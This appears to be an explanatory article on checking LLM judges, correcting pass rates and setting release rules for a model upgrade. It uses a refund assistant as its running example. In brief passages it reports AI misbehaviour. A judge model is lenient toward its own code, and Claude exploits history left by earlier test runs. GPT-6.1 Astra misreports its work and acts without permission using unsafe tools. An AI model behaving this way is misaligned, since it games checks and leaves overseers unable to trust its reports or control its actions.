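*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether an LLM judge is about as good as another person. The test needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 examples.

1. Set one person aside, say the returns manager.
2. For each reply, count how many of the other people's labels match the judge's, and how many match the manager's.
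3. Work out how often the judge does at least as well as the manager, and how often the manager does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the manager's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the fact that a judge costs far less than a person.
5. Repeat with each person set aside, and correct for having run several tests.

The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people. Calderon and colleagues set the margin ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. It is largest for experts because their labels cost the most.

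Suppose the manager matches the other two better on 12 of 100 replies, the judge does on 8, and the manager and judge tie on 80. The judge does at least as well as the manager on 88% of replies, and the manager does at least as well as the judge on 92%. With the margin ε at 0.2, the judge's four-point shortfall is well within the margin and the judge wins (*p* is about 0.0003). With ε at 0.1, the same data give a *p* of about 0.09 and the judge doesn't win. Because the result can depend on the margin, the team should choose it before collecting labels.

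Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. But with a plain prompt, none passed on MT-Bench, the benchmark that had made LLM judges popular. Results also varied within a dataset, so passing on one criterion doesn't show that a judge will pass on another. When models scored images of skin lesions, all of them passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

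Those models are old now. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a successor and tries it on 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. The new test doesn't need the same people to label every example, so it works for teams whose graders vary. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each example, replaces one with the judge's, and checks how much agreement among the three falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by a tenth. If agreement among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so agreement with the judge included may fall to 0.56. To allow for chance, the test requires agreement to stay above that minimum in about 95% of the draws.

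Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. Some of the extra passes may be luck, since each model got up to five tries. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. An automatic prompt-tuning tool, tested only on the open-weight models, didn't raise the pass rate. The task affected the results most. Every judge passed at identifying the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but with the standard prompt, none passed on a dataset about loneliness. People's agreement on that dataset was 0.90, and swapping in the best judge lowered it to 0.61.

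One dataset in the study has correct answers, so it shows whether passing reflects accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 examples were often sufficient.

The test is also unreliable when people hardly agree with each other, because replacing one of them with anything then makes little difference. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once agreement among people fell below 0.1, so the researchers advise using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The physicians' verdicts on HealthBench would qualify, but several of the study's datasets of human preferences did not.

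If the judge passed this test, the refund team could treat it as a fair substitute for one more human grader. Model B's true pass rate could still differ from 82%, because even a person who grades as well as the rest of the staff can pass too many bad replies.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

So far, we have treated the manager's label as the truth. But if a reply tells the customer that the money will take "about a week", and the bank takes five working days, the manager could reasonably pass or fail it. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how such cases affect the checking of judges.

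They compare two ways of asking for a rating. In forced choice, the rater picks one option. With a response set, the rater picks every reasonable option, so the manager could tick both "pass" and "fail" for the reply about the week.

Forcing a choice between "pass" and "fail" can hide both agreement and disagreement. If the manager and the judge would each accept either verdict, but she picks "fail" and the judge picks "pass", the records show a disagreement that isn't there. If she thinks only "pass" is right, while the judge would accept either and happens to pick "pass", the records show an agreement that may not hold next time.

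Judges differ widely in how they settle these cases. In one task, models rated the fluency of summaries. When a model chose the negative option, the chance that it would also have accepted the positive one ranged from about 10% to 53% across models.

Guerdan and colleagues then took 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models from 2024 or earlier. They picked the judge that scored best on each of several agreement measures, then tested how well it filtered out bad content and estimated how common a property is, which is what a pass rate does. Choosing by standard measures often led to the wrong judge. On summary fluency, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the smallest estimation error, but the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one agreement measure. Choosing by that measure would have added 28 percentage points of error. The paper's final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating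 Indeterminacy*, added a ninth model and reports that standard methods can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one chosen using response sets.

The main weakness is that the researchers had only forced choices from people and had to simulate the response sets. They varied how often someone who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. The damage grew with that rate, so the size of the problem in a real product depends on the rate there, which hardly anyone has measured.

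Guerdan and colleagues make four recommendations, in order of preference:

- Tell raters what to do when both verdicts seem reasonable, or give them a "maybe" option with a clear definition.
- If that isn't possible, collect response sets. Then compare, for each option, the share of people who accept it with the share of the judge's runs that do. If 80% of people accept "pass" and 50% accept "fail", and the judge's figures are 90% and 20%, the squared error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10.
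- If forced choices are all the team has, ask for both kinds of rating on a small subset and use it to estimate the rest. In the experiments, about 100 such pairs worked almost as well as complete data.
- If even that is out of reach, compare the whole distribution of human ratings with the judge's instead of comparing majority verdicts. This needs several people's ratings of each reply.

The first option suits the shop. The manager can rule that any estimate of timing fails unless it gives a number of working days, and both she and the judge can apply that rule. For cases that no rule settles, she can use a third label, "either". If 83% of replies clearly pass, 5% are "either" and 12% fail, the pass rate is between 83% and 88%. The correction below assumes that someone has already settled the "either" cases.

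### Correcting the pass rate

Once the team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true pass rate from the raw one. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) take this method from epidemiology, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

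The judge passes two kinds of reply, good ones that it gets right and bad ones that it misses:

raw pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

raw pass rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (raw pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

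Suppose the labels show a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Then model A's true rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.833, and model B's is (0.82 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.867. Model A's figure can be checked with 1,000 replies, of which 833 are good. The judge passes 90% of the good ones, or 750, and 30% of the 167 bad ones, or 50. The total is 800, which matches model A's 0.80 pass rate.

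Both corrected rates are higher than the raw ones, which may seem odd for a judge that misses 30% of bad replies. But there are few bad replies to miss, and many good ones to fail by mistake. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

This judge underrates models whose true accuracy is above 75% and overrates those below it. A model that was right half the time would get a raw score of 60%, and one that was right 95% of the time would get 87%. The judge shrinks the differences between models, so a two-point gap between raw scores becomes 3.3 points after correction.

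The denominator is Youden's *J*. When *J* is small, dividing by it makes any error in the inputs much larger. When *J* is zero, the judge is no better than chance and the corrected score is undefined.

### How certain the corrected rate is

The team estimated the sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels, so the corrected rate inherits their uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

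variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

Here *p* is the raw pass rate on *n* test cases, *θ* is the corrected rate, *q*₁ is the sensitivity from *m*₁ good replies, and *q*₀ is the specificity from *m*₀ bad ones. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side. (The interval they recommend also adjusts for small samples.)

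For model B, with 1,000 test cases and 100 human labels of each kind, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could be from about 77% to 96%. Without the correction, the team would have reported 82%, plus or minus 2.4 points. That interval is narrower, but it is centered on an estimate biased by the judge's errors.

About 79% of the variance inside the square brackets comes from the sensitivity, 17% from the test cases and 4% from the specificity. Running the judge on a million more requests would narrow the interval only to about 0.09 either way. Labelling more good replies would help more, since most of model B's replies are good and a small error in the sensitivity affects all of them. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten replies of each kind to estimate the two error rates roughly, then dividing the remaining labels to make the interval as short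 as possible. An even split works well for tuning a judge but isn't the best one for correcting its score. Here, labelling 162 good and 38 bad replies would narrow the interval to about 0.08 either way.

Before using any formula, the team should consider a simpler method, in which the manager labels 200 of model B's replies chosen at random and counts the passes. Her interval would be about 0.05 either way, half as wide as the corrected one, with the same number of labels and no judge. With a judge this weak, the correction saves labour only if the team can reuse the same labels for many versions and models.

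### Why one correction may not fit two models

Reusing the labels assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on every model. Suppose the manager labelled only model A's replies and found that the judge's specificity was 0.70. Model B writes longer and more confident replies, and its mistakes about the policy are persuasive. The judge's specificity on model B's replies is 0.50, so model B's true rate is (0.82 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.80.

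| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Corrected with model A's specificity for both | 0.833 | 0.867 |
| Corrected with each model's own specificity | 0.833 | 0.80 |

Model A was better all along. The shared correction didn't just miss this, it made model B's false lead bigger.

Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was lenient towards its own failed code, which means its specificity as a judge was lower for its own code than for other models' code. According to the hamel.dev guide, it is usually fine to use a product's own model as the judge, because what matters is how well the judge matches human labels. That is a fair argument when evaluating one model, but a comparison of two models needs human labels for replies from both.

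Using separate labels for each model removes the bias but increases the uncertainty. With 100 good and 100 bad replies from each model, the interval around the difference in this example is about 17 points either way, so the team couldn't tell which model is better.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) simulates this problem for two models whose true rates differ by five points. Even when *J* was only 0.05 higher on one model than on the other, the shared correction's 95% intervals contained the true difference less than 95% of the time, and the shortfall grew as the judge got weaker. In another set of runs, *J* was 0.3 on one model and rose from 0.3 to 0.6 on the other. By 0.6, the corrected difference was further from the truth than the raw one.

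### PPI++

Fiedler's simulations also included a method called PPI++, a refined form of prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = pass rate in the human labels + *λ* × (judge's pass rate on the test set − judge's pass rate on the labelled set)

Suppose the manager labels 200 random replies from model B and passes 85%. The judge passes 80% of the same 200 but 82% of the full 1,000. The 200 were apparently a slightly harder batch than usual, so her figure should go up a little. The number *λ* determines how much, and the method chooses it to make the variance as small as possible. Fiedler gives the approximation

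*λ* ≈ *θ*(1 − *θ*)*J* / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

which is about 0.47 here. The estimate is 0.85 + 0.47 × 0.02, or about 0.86.

If the judge is useless, *J* and *λ* are both zero, and the estimate is just the manager's own count. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by *J*, so it is undefined in that case. The table below compares approximate 95% intervals for a true rate of 0.867, with 200 labels and, where the method uses a judge, 1,000 other test replies.

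| Method | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70 | Sensitivity and specificity 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.047 | ±0.047 |
| Correction, with 100 good and 100 bad replies | ±0.096 | ±0.034 |
| PPI++ | ±0.041 | ±0.026 |

With the weaker judge, PPI++ helps about as much as 60 extra labels would. That benefit is modest, which suggests that the team would gain more from a better judge than from a better formula.

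### A test on maths and biology questions

Fiedler also compared the methods on real data from MMLU-Pro, where an answer key shows which answers are correct. The table gives Gemma 3 12B's estimated lead over Qwen 2.5 7B in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Maths (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
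| Correction, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but the raw scores put it almost 13 points behind. The shared correction widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval far from the true difference, so anyone relying on it would have confidently picked the wrong model. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal.

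In biology, the labels would have shown that Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its *J* was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. PPI++ got the direction right but exaggerated the lead, and doubling the number of labels only narrowed the interval around the exaggerated figure (9.0 to 19.5). In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the estimator that gives the most convenient answer.

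The maths result is more worrying because the problem was harder to spot. *J* was 0.40 on one model and 0.52 on the other, and the interval for the difference included zero, so a careful team might well have decided that shared labels were safe. Yet the shared correction made one of two nearly equal models look clearly better. An interval that includes zero can mean that the judge performs similarly on both models, or that there are too few labels to detect a difference.

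This is one benchmark with small, older models, and it doesn't show how often reversals happen in practice, but a single reversal can lead a team to ship the wrong model.

### Choosing a method

The two methods need different labelled sets, and mixing them up causes errors that no interval will show.

| | Rogan–Gladen correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| Which replies to label | Can include extra bad ones, if they are typical bad ones | A random sample of the model's own replies |
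| The share of good replies changes after labelling | Still valid if the judge's error rates stay the same | May be biased, so label a new sample |
| A second model | Can reuse the labels only if the judge's error rates are the same on both | Needs its own labels |
| The judge is weak | The interval becomes very wide | Little better than the human labels alone |

The first row matters most to a team that has just finished tuning a judge, because the team's test set is half passes and half fails by design. PPI++ starts from the labelled pass rate, so with this set its estimate would start at 50%. The Rogan–Gladen correction can safely use the same set because it measures the judge's accuracy on good and bad replies separately.

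The correction is the better choice when the mix of requests changes but the model doesn't. After Christmas the shop gets many more late returns, and more of model A's replies may be wrong. If the judge still spots wrong replies equally well, last autumn's sensitivity and specificity still apply. Lee and colleagues show that other methods, including the family PPI++ belongs to, can become biased under such a shift. But if late returns produce subtler mistakes, the specificity has changed too, so the manager should label some of the new replies to check.

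For choosing between models A and B, PPI++ with separate labels for each model is safer. The team draws 200 test requests at random, and the manager grades both models' replies without knowing which model wrote which. At two minutes each, the 400 replies take about 13 hours. She can use the same labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each model, although the specificity estimate will be rough with only about 30 bad replies per model.

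The team should report which method it used, the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each model with intervals, and whether the models shared labels. Fiedler recommends all of this. Otherwise, someone who reads only "model B: 87%" can't tell whether the number came directly from human labels or from a correction formula. In the shop's case, the interval around the difference would be about 6 points either way, somewhat less if the two models tend to fail on the same requests, so 400 labels are too few to confirm a three-point lead.

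## Setting the release rule

The 400 labels gave the refund team a fair estimate for each model but couldn't separate the two, and the team still has to decide whether to switch. A release rule is a set of conditions, fixed before anyone sees the results, under which a team will release a version, hold it back or test it further. Without one, people argue about the conditions afterwards, when everybody knows which answer favours which model. (The shop's numbers below are invented, as before.)

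### Blocking and tradable criteria

For each criterion, the team can ask whether it would accept more failures in exchange for something else. The shop might accept slightly stiffer replies from a model that costs half as much, so tone is tradable. It wouldn't accept more $140 refunds paid without an employee's approval, however pleasant the replies became, so the hand-over criterion is blocking. A blocking criterion sets a limit on failures that no gain elsewhere can justify exceeding. The limit can be above zero, since no language model can be guaranteed never to fail.

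Microsoft similarly divides its metrics for GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions, the edits that a code editor proposes while a programmer types. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes target metrics that a new version should improve and guardrail metrics that it must not harm. When the team merged two of its three models into one, the targets included speed and shorter output, and the guardrails included how many suggestions users accepted or dismissed. The merged model cut the time before a suggestion appeared by 6.77% and shortened its output by 58.93%, with no statistically significant harm to the guardrails.

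### Three ways to combine the results

The hamel.dev guide suggests a pass-all rate, the share of test cases in which a response meets every criterion. This rate falls quickly as criteria are added. If a model meets each of five criteria 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, the pass-all rate is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. It would be 95% if the same responses failed every criterion, and 75% if no response failed more than one. The team should therefore count the responses that meet every criterion instead of multiplying the rates for each criterion.

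A weighted total averages the criteria according to their importance. The guide discourages complicated versions, because a score that climbs from 3.2 to 3.7 makes people feel good without telling them what improved for users. The third option is a separate threshold for each criterion. Here are all three for the refund assistant, treating failures as independent and counting a criterion that doesn't apply as met:

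| | Weight | Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over refunds above $100 | 4 | 99% | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| Accurate about the returns policy | 3 | 85% | 87.0% | 88.5% |
| Gives the next step | 2 | 80% | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Doesn't question the customer's honesty | 1 | 95% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| Weighted total | | | 92.5% | 93.9% |
| Pass-all rate | | | 71% | 80% |

Model B does better than model A on both single numbers, but it would pay out large refunds without approval eight times as often, and it fails only when each check has its own threshold. The guide's compromise would also work here. It uses one pass-all rate for the checks that should block a release and another for problems the team can tolerate.

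Separate thresholds also make it more likely that a good version will be rejected. If a good version has a 5% chance of missing each of four thresholds through bad luck, and the misses are independent, it will miss at least one about 19% of the time.

### Thresholds from costs and from the current version

The team can derive the most important threshold in the table by multiplying the returns manager's estimate of what each failure costs the shop by how often that failure happens.

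| Failure | Cost each | Model A, per 1,000 requests | Model B, per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hand-over | $150 | 5 × $150 = $750 | 40 × $150 = $6,000 |
| Wrong policy term | $10 | 130 × $10 = $1,300 | 115 × $10 = $1,150 |
| No next step | $4 | 150 × $4 = $600 | 50 × $4 = $200 |
| Questions the customer's honesty | $10 | 40 × $10 = $400 | 10 × $10 = $100 |
| Total | | $3,050 | $7,450 |

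If the assistant saves $5 of staff time per request, or $5,000 per 1,000 requests, only model A is worth running. The same comparison would also decide whether to launch a first version, when there is no earlier one to compare against.

Since model A is already in use, model B should replace it only if its failures cost less than model A's. Model B's failures other than missed hand-overs cost $1,450, which leaves $1,600 before the two models cost the same. Each missed hand-over costs $150, so model B reaches that limit at about 11 per 1,000 requests, and the threshold should be about 98.9%.

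The team should apply that limit to the worse end of the confidence interval. Four missed hand-overs in 1,000 test requests are compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.0%, and five with 1.2%, so model B could miss four at most. Model A missed five and would narrowly fail the same test, so the team needs more test requests before it reconsiders its judgment of model A.

A cost table is also a weighted total, but its weights are in dollars, so the manager can dispute them. It works badly for harms nobody can price, such as showing one customer another's address, so those belong among the blocking criteria.

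The engineers can do better than wait for a more careful model by making the shop's software refuse any payment above $100 that an employee hasn't approved. The guide calls this kind of check a guardrail and recommends it for clear-cut, serious failures that code can detect in milliseconds. Model B could still annoy a customer by trying to make such a payment, but it couldn't lose the shop $140.

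### Suites for new abilities and for old ones

Different kinds of test suites need different thresholds. Anthropic distinguishes capability suites, which measure what a model can't yet do reliably, from regression suites, which check that it can still do what it used to. A capability suite should start with a low pass rate, and a regression suite should stay near 100%. Once a model does well on a capability suite, the suite's tasks can "graduate" to the regression suite.

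Suppose the team wants the assistant to handle orders split across two deliveries, and model A does this correctly 30% of the time. If model B scored 45%, that would be a welcome improvement, and a release rule that demanded 90% would be pointless. But if model B fails an ordinary request to refund an unopened toaster after a week, the team should find out why before release.

Averaging the two suites' scores hides both results. A suite that is too easy can also hide an improvement. The code review company Qodo was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its one-attempt tests missed the model's gains on longer and more complex work.

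Both suites need cases where the assistant should act and cases where it shouldn't. Anthropic learned this from testing web search in its Claude app, where a suite that only rewards searching would produce a model that searches for almost everything. If the refund team collected only late returns, a model that refused everybody would get full marks. The Copilot team keeps separate sets of editing situations called MustHave, NiceToHave and MustAvoid. MustAvoid contains cases where the model could easily make an undesirable suggestion, and it has its own score.

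### Repeated trials

The same model can pass a test case in the morning and fail it in the afternoon. Two measures describe this in opposite ways. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. For a model that succeeds 75% of the time on every attempt,

pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

Pass@*k* suits a tool that produces several drafts for a person to choose from. Anthropic recommends pass^*k* for agents that deal with customers, who expect the same treatment each time.

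The 42% figure holds only if every request is equally hard. If the model always succeeded on three quarters of the requests and always failed on the rest, its average and its pass^3 would both be 75%. With a 75% average, pass^3 can't be lower than 42%. The gap between the average and pass^3 helps engineers tell constant failures from occasional ones. A request that always fails probably needs a fix to the prompt or the data, while one that fails occasionally is harder to trace.

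To estimate pass^3 from more than three runs, the team can calculate the share of every possible group of three runs that contains only successes. With 6 successes in 8 runs, 20 of the 56 possible groups contain only successes, so the estimate is 36%. Each run should start from a clean copy of the environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history left by earlier runs.

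Requiring the regression suite to pass completely is a poor rule because a model can fail a case by chance. A model that succeeds 99% of the time on each of 50 cases will pass all 50 in only about 61% of runs. A better rule is to rerun each failed case several times and block the release if the case keeps failing, or if even one failure would be serious.

### A paired comparison

With the payment guardrail in place, the team mainly needs to know whether model B is accurate enough about the returns policy. The manager and a support agent label both models' replies to 1,000 random requests, again with the models' names hidden. The labeling takes about 67 hours, so the team will not do it often.

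| | Model B passes | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model A passes | 830 | 40 |
| Model A fails | 55 | 75 |

Model B leads by 88.5% to 87.0%. On 905 of the requests the models either both passed or both failed, so the comparison depends on the other 95. With *b* cases that only model B passes, *c* that only model A passes and *n* in all,

lead = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*

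The lead is 15/1,000, or 1.5 points, and the standard error is 0.97 points. The 95% interval is therefore 1.5 ± 1.9, or about −0.4 to 3.4, which includes zero. McNemar's test, which uses only the 95 disagreements, also shows no significant difference at the 5% level. Two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 55 to 40 about 15% of the time.

Using the same requests for both models made the interval much narrower. If the team had given each model its own 1,000 requests and got the same pass rates, the interval would have been 2.9 points either way. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the two designs on 40 pairs of models and found that the unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many cases as the paired test, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. The difference is larger when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same cases.

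Even so, the team would need about 3,300 paired requests to have an 80% chance of confirming a 1.5-point lead. All this assumes the team trusts its labels. If the labels came from an LLM judge, the team would first have to correct for the judge's errors on each model.

### Choosing the margin first

The team hasn't shown that model B is better, but if model B is cheaper or faster, the team may only need to know that it isn't much worse. The team can check this with a non-inferiority test, which tests whether the new version could be worse by more than a margin, the largest loss the team will accept. With a margin of 2 points, model B passes because the bottom of its interval is only 0.4 points below zero. Omar and colleagues used the same kind of test to compare LLM judges with human graders.

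| 95% interval for model B's lead, in points | What the team has shown |
|---|---|
| 0.3 to 4.1 | Model B is better |
| −0.4 to 3.4 | Model B is no more than 2 points worse, but may not be better |
| −1.7 to −0.1 | Model B is worse, by less than 2 points |
| −3.4 to 0.4 | Neither, so the team needs more cases |
| −5.9 to −2.1 | Model B is more than 2 points worse |

Many teams use a looser rule and release a version if tests find no statistically significant decline. Small tests pass this rule more easily because they are less likely to detect a real decline. Suppose the refund team had labelled only 100 requests, with 4 that only model B passed and 11 that only model A passed. Model B would trail by 7 points, with an interval from −14.5 to 0.5. The interval includes zero, so the decline isn't significant, but model B could still be 14 points worse. Soumik makes the same point about 400 paired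 cases, where a non-significant difference means "no evidence of effect" rather than no effect.

Microsoft treats the absence of a significant decline as "necessary but not sufficient". The Copilot team also looks at the direction and width of each interval, and delays a release if the results are too uncertain to rule out harm. This is a sound precaution, but it leaves people to judge, after seeing the results, how much uncertainty is too much.

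The margin should be based on the cost of errors. With 10,000 monthly requests, a margin of two percentage points allows 200 extra wrong policy terms, which at $10 each cost the shop $2,000 a month. If model B saves less than that, the margin is too wide.

The team has to set the margin before seeing the results, because almost any result passes if the margin is wide enough. If the split had gone the other way, with model B trailing by 1.5 points and an interval from −3.4 to 0.4, someone who liked model B could have argued that 3.5 points was a reasonable margin all along. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested whether compressed coding models were more than 3 points worse than the top version of the same size, and states that the margin was "chosen after seeing the data". For two model sizes the adjusted *p*-value was 0.051, just above the usual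 0.05 cutoff, so both would have passed with a slightly wider margin.

The team also needs a fixed minimum, such as 85% accuracy, because five releases in a row, each 2 points worse than the last, would lose 10 points without breaking the rule. It should also count how many candidates it tries. If it tests 20 new prompts that are all exactly as good as the old one, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly better.

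### What live tests add

An A/B test can measure outcomes that labelled replies don't show, such as whether customers write again about the same refund. It also tests the whole product, not just the model. The Copilot team found that not showing an ignored suggestion again cut dismissals by 22.4%, with the model unchanged.

The drawback is time. Most of the Copilot experiments ran for 7 days or more, on a product with far more users than the shop has. If 20% of customers write again within a week, detecting a fall to 18% takes about 6,000 requests per version, which is more than a month of the shop's traffic.

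A team could save that time if offline scores predicted live results, but published studies disagree about how well they do. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a model's predictions of how often users would react with a "love" button correlated at 0.95 with the actual change across 10 versions of a chatbot. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.668 between an LLM judge's overall scores for proposed strategies and their results in A/B tests. Squaring a correlation gives *R*², the share of the variation in live results that the offline score accounts for. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), Schultzberg had an LLM judge rate how clearly headlines told readers what they would get, and compared the ratings with clicks.

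| Study | Offline score | Live result | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* | Predicted "love" reactions | "Love" reactions, 10 versions | 0.90 |
| *A/B Agent* | Judge's overall score for a strategy | A/B test results | 0.45 |
| Schultzberg | Judge's rating of a headline's clarity | Clicks, 183 headline changes | 0.02 |

An offline score predicts a live metric better when the two measure similar things. The top row is less impressive than it looks, because its model predicted the same user reaction it was trained on, and because users' approval can rise as responses get worse, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. The paper also warns that other user signals were less predictable. Schultzberg deliberately chose an offline score and a live metric that don't match, since a clear headline can give readers less reason to click.

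Vendors' accuracy figures deserve more suspicion. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that collections of past A/B tests mostly contain successful changes, so a judge that always prefers the new page is right 75% to 85% of the time without helping anyone decide which changes to deploy.

Schultzberg turns the relationship into a rule with three outcomes: release the change, drop it or send it to an A/B test. The team needs a record of past changes with both an offline and a live result for each. From these it estimates

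predicted live effect = average live effect + slope × (offline gain − average offline gain)

and the spread of actual results around the prediction. It releases the change only if the chance of no live benefit is below a limit, say 10%.

Schultzberg gives the example of a support agent much like the shop's, with an *R*² of 0.6 and an offline standard error of one point. The rule is then to release changes that gain at least 2.94 points offline and drop those that lose at least 3.02. About 80% of changes fall in between and still need an A/B test, as would model B, with its gain of 1.5 points. With the same figures, model B's predicted live effect is 0.05 + 0.093 × (1.5 − 0.5), or 0.14 points, with a standard deviation of 0.22. There is therefore about a 25% chance that switching wouldn't help customers.

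The record must be long and consist of comparable changes. In simulations with a 5% limit on harmful or useless releases, the estimated rule exceeded the limit 20% of the time with 100 past changes and 6% of the time with 400. A team that starts releasing on offline scores alone also stops learning whether those scores are still predictive, so Schultzberg advises still sending a random share of those releases to an A/B test. The refund team has no such record, so for now it can use offline scores to stop a bad version but not to replace the live test.

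A good live test result can't make up for failing a blocking criterion either. Customers who get a refund on a 45-day-old kettle won't write again to complain, so the metric would improve while the shop lost money.

### An objection without a reason

Suppose model B meets every condition, but the support agent says that its replies feel wrong and can't say why. A reasonable compromise is for such an objection to delay the release by a fixed time, perhaps three working days, while the team looks for evidence of the problem. If the team ignores her objection, it may repeat OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o, but if an objection alone can block a release, anyone can stop a version they dislike.

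The agent first picks out the replies that bother her most. Then she reads 20 pairs of replies with the models' names hidden and picks the reply in each pair that feels wrong. If she picks model B at least 15 times, which would happen by luck about 2% of the time, she is reacting to a real difference, though it may be harmless, such as shorter sentences. The manager reads the same pairs and tries to describe the fault, and the team counts how often it occurs in a random sample. If the agent can't tell the models apart, the release goes ahead and someone records her objection in case customers later raise it too.

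The Copilot team's testers noticed that the model sometimes wrote the right code a line or two away from where it belonged, a failure that neither the offline benchmarks nor the live experiments had caught. The team collected such failures into 19 must-pass cases, which it later ran on every candidate before any slower test. It also delays a release if testers find a decline they consider unacceptable, regardless of the metrics.

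Sometimes an agent's reaction will be consistent but still unexplained after three days. The manager then has to decide whether to release, and should give the possible harm more weight than the strength of the agent's feeling. A vague worry about a reply's rhythm can wait until after release, but a worry that the assistant is manipulating upset customers should be addressed first, even if it is just as vague.

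### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, The Wall Street Journal), the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it wasn't reliable enough to release.

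Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The model could easily have passed on a weighted total, since its gains and its faults had a common source. OpenAI evidently treated honesty and staying within the task as conditions for release. By its own account, the company had used its deception tests in early 2025 mainly to track progress rather than to stop a launch, so this is a change.

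The comparison with the predecessor also mattered, because a deception score means little by itself but a rise from one version to the next is hard to dismiss. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which leaves open whether the bar was a number fixed in advance or a judgement made after the results came in. Either way, measured shortfalls on named behaviours stopped the release, a check that the GPT-4o launch had lacked.

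### The refund team's rule

Before labelling anything, the refund team could write its own bar on one page:

1. The payment guardrail works in every test, and no regression case fails repeatedly.
2. On 1,000 paired requests, model B's accuracy about the policy is at least 85%, and the bottom of the interval for its lead is above −2 points.
3. If the interval is too wide to decide, the team labels another 1,000 requests, once. Adding cases until the result looks right would defeat the purpose of the margin.
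4. Next steps and tone may each get slightly worse if the manager thinks the savings are worth it, and she writes down why.
5. Nobody has an objection that is still within its three days.
6. Model B then goes to a tenth of customers for two weeks, and the team restores model A if complaints or wrong payments exceed a number it has already agreed.

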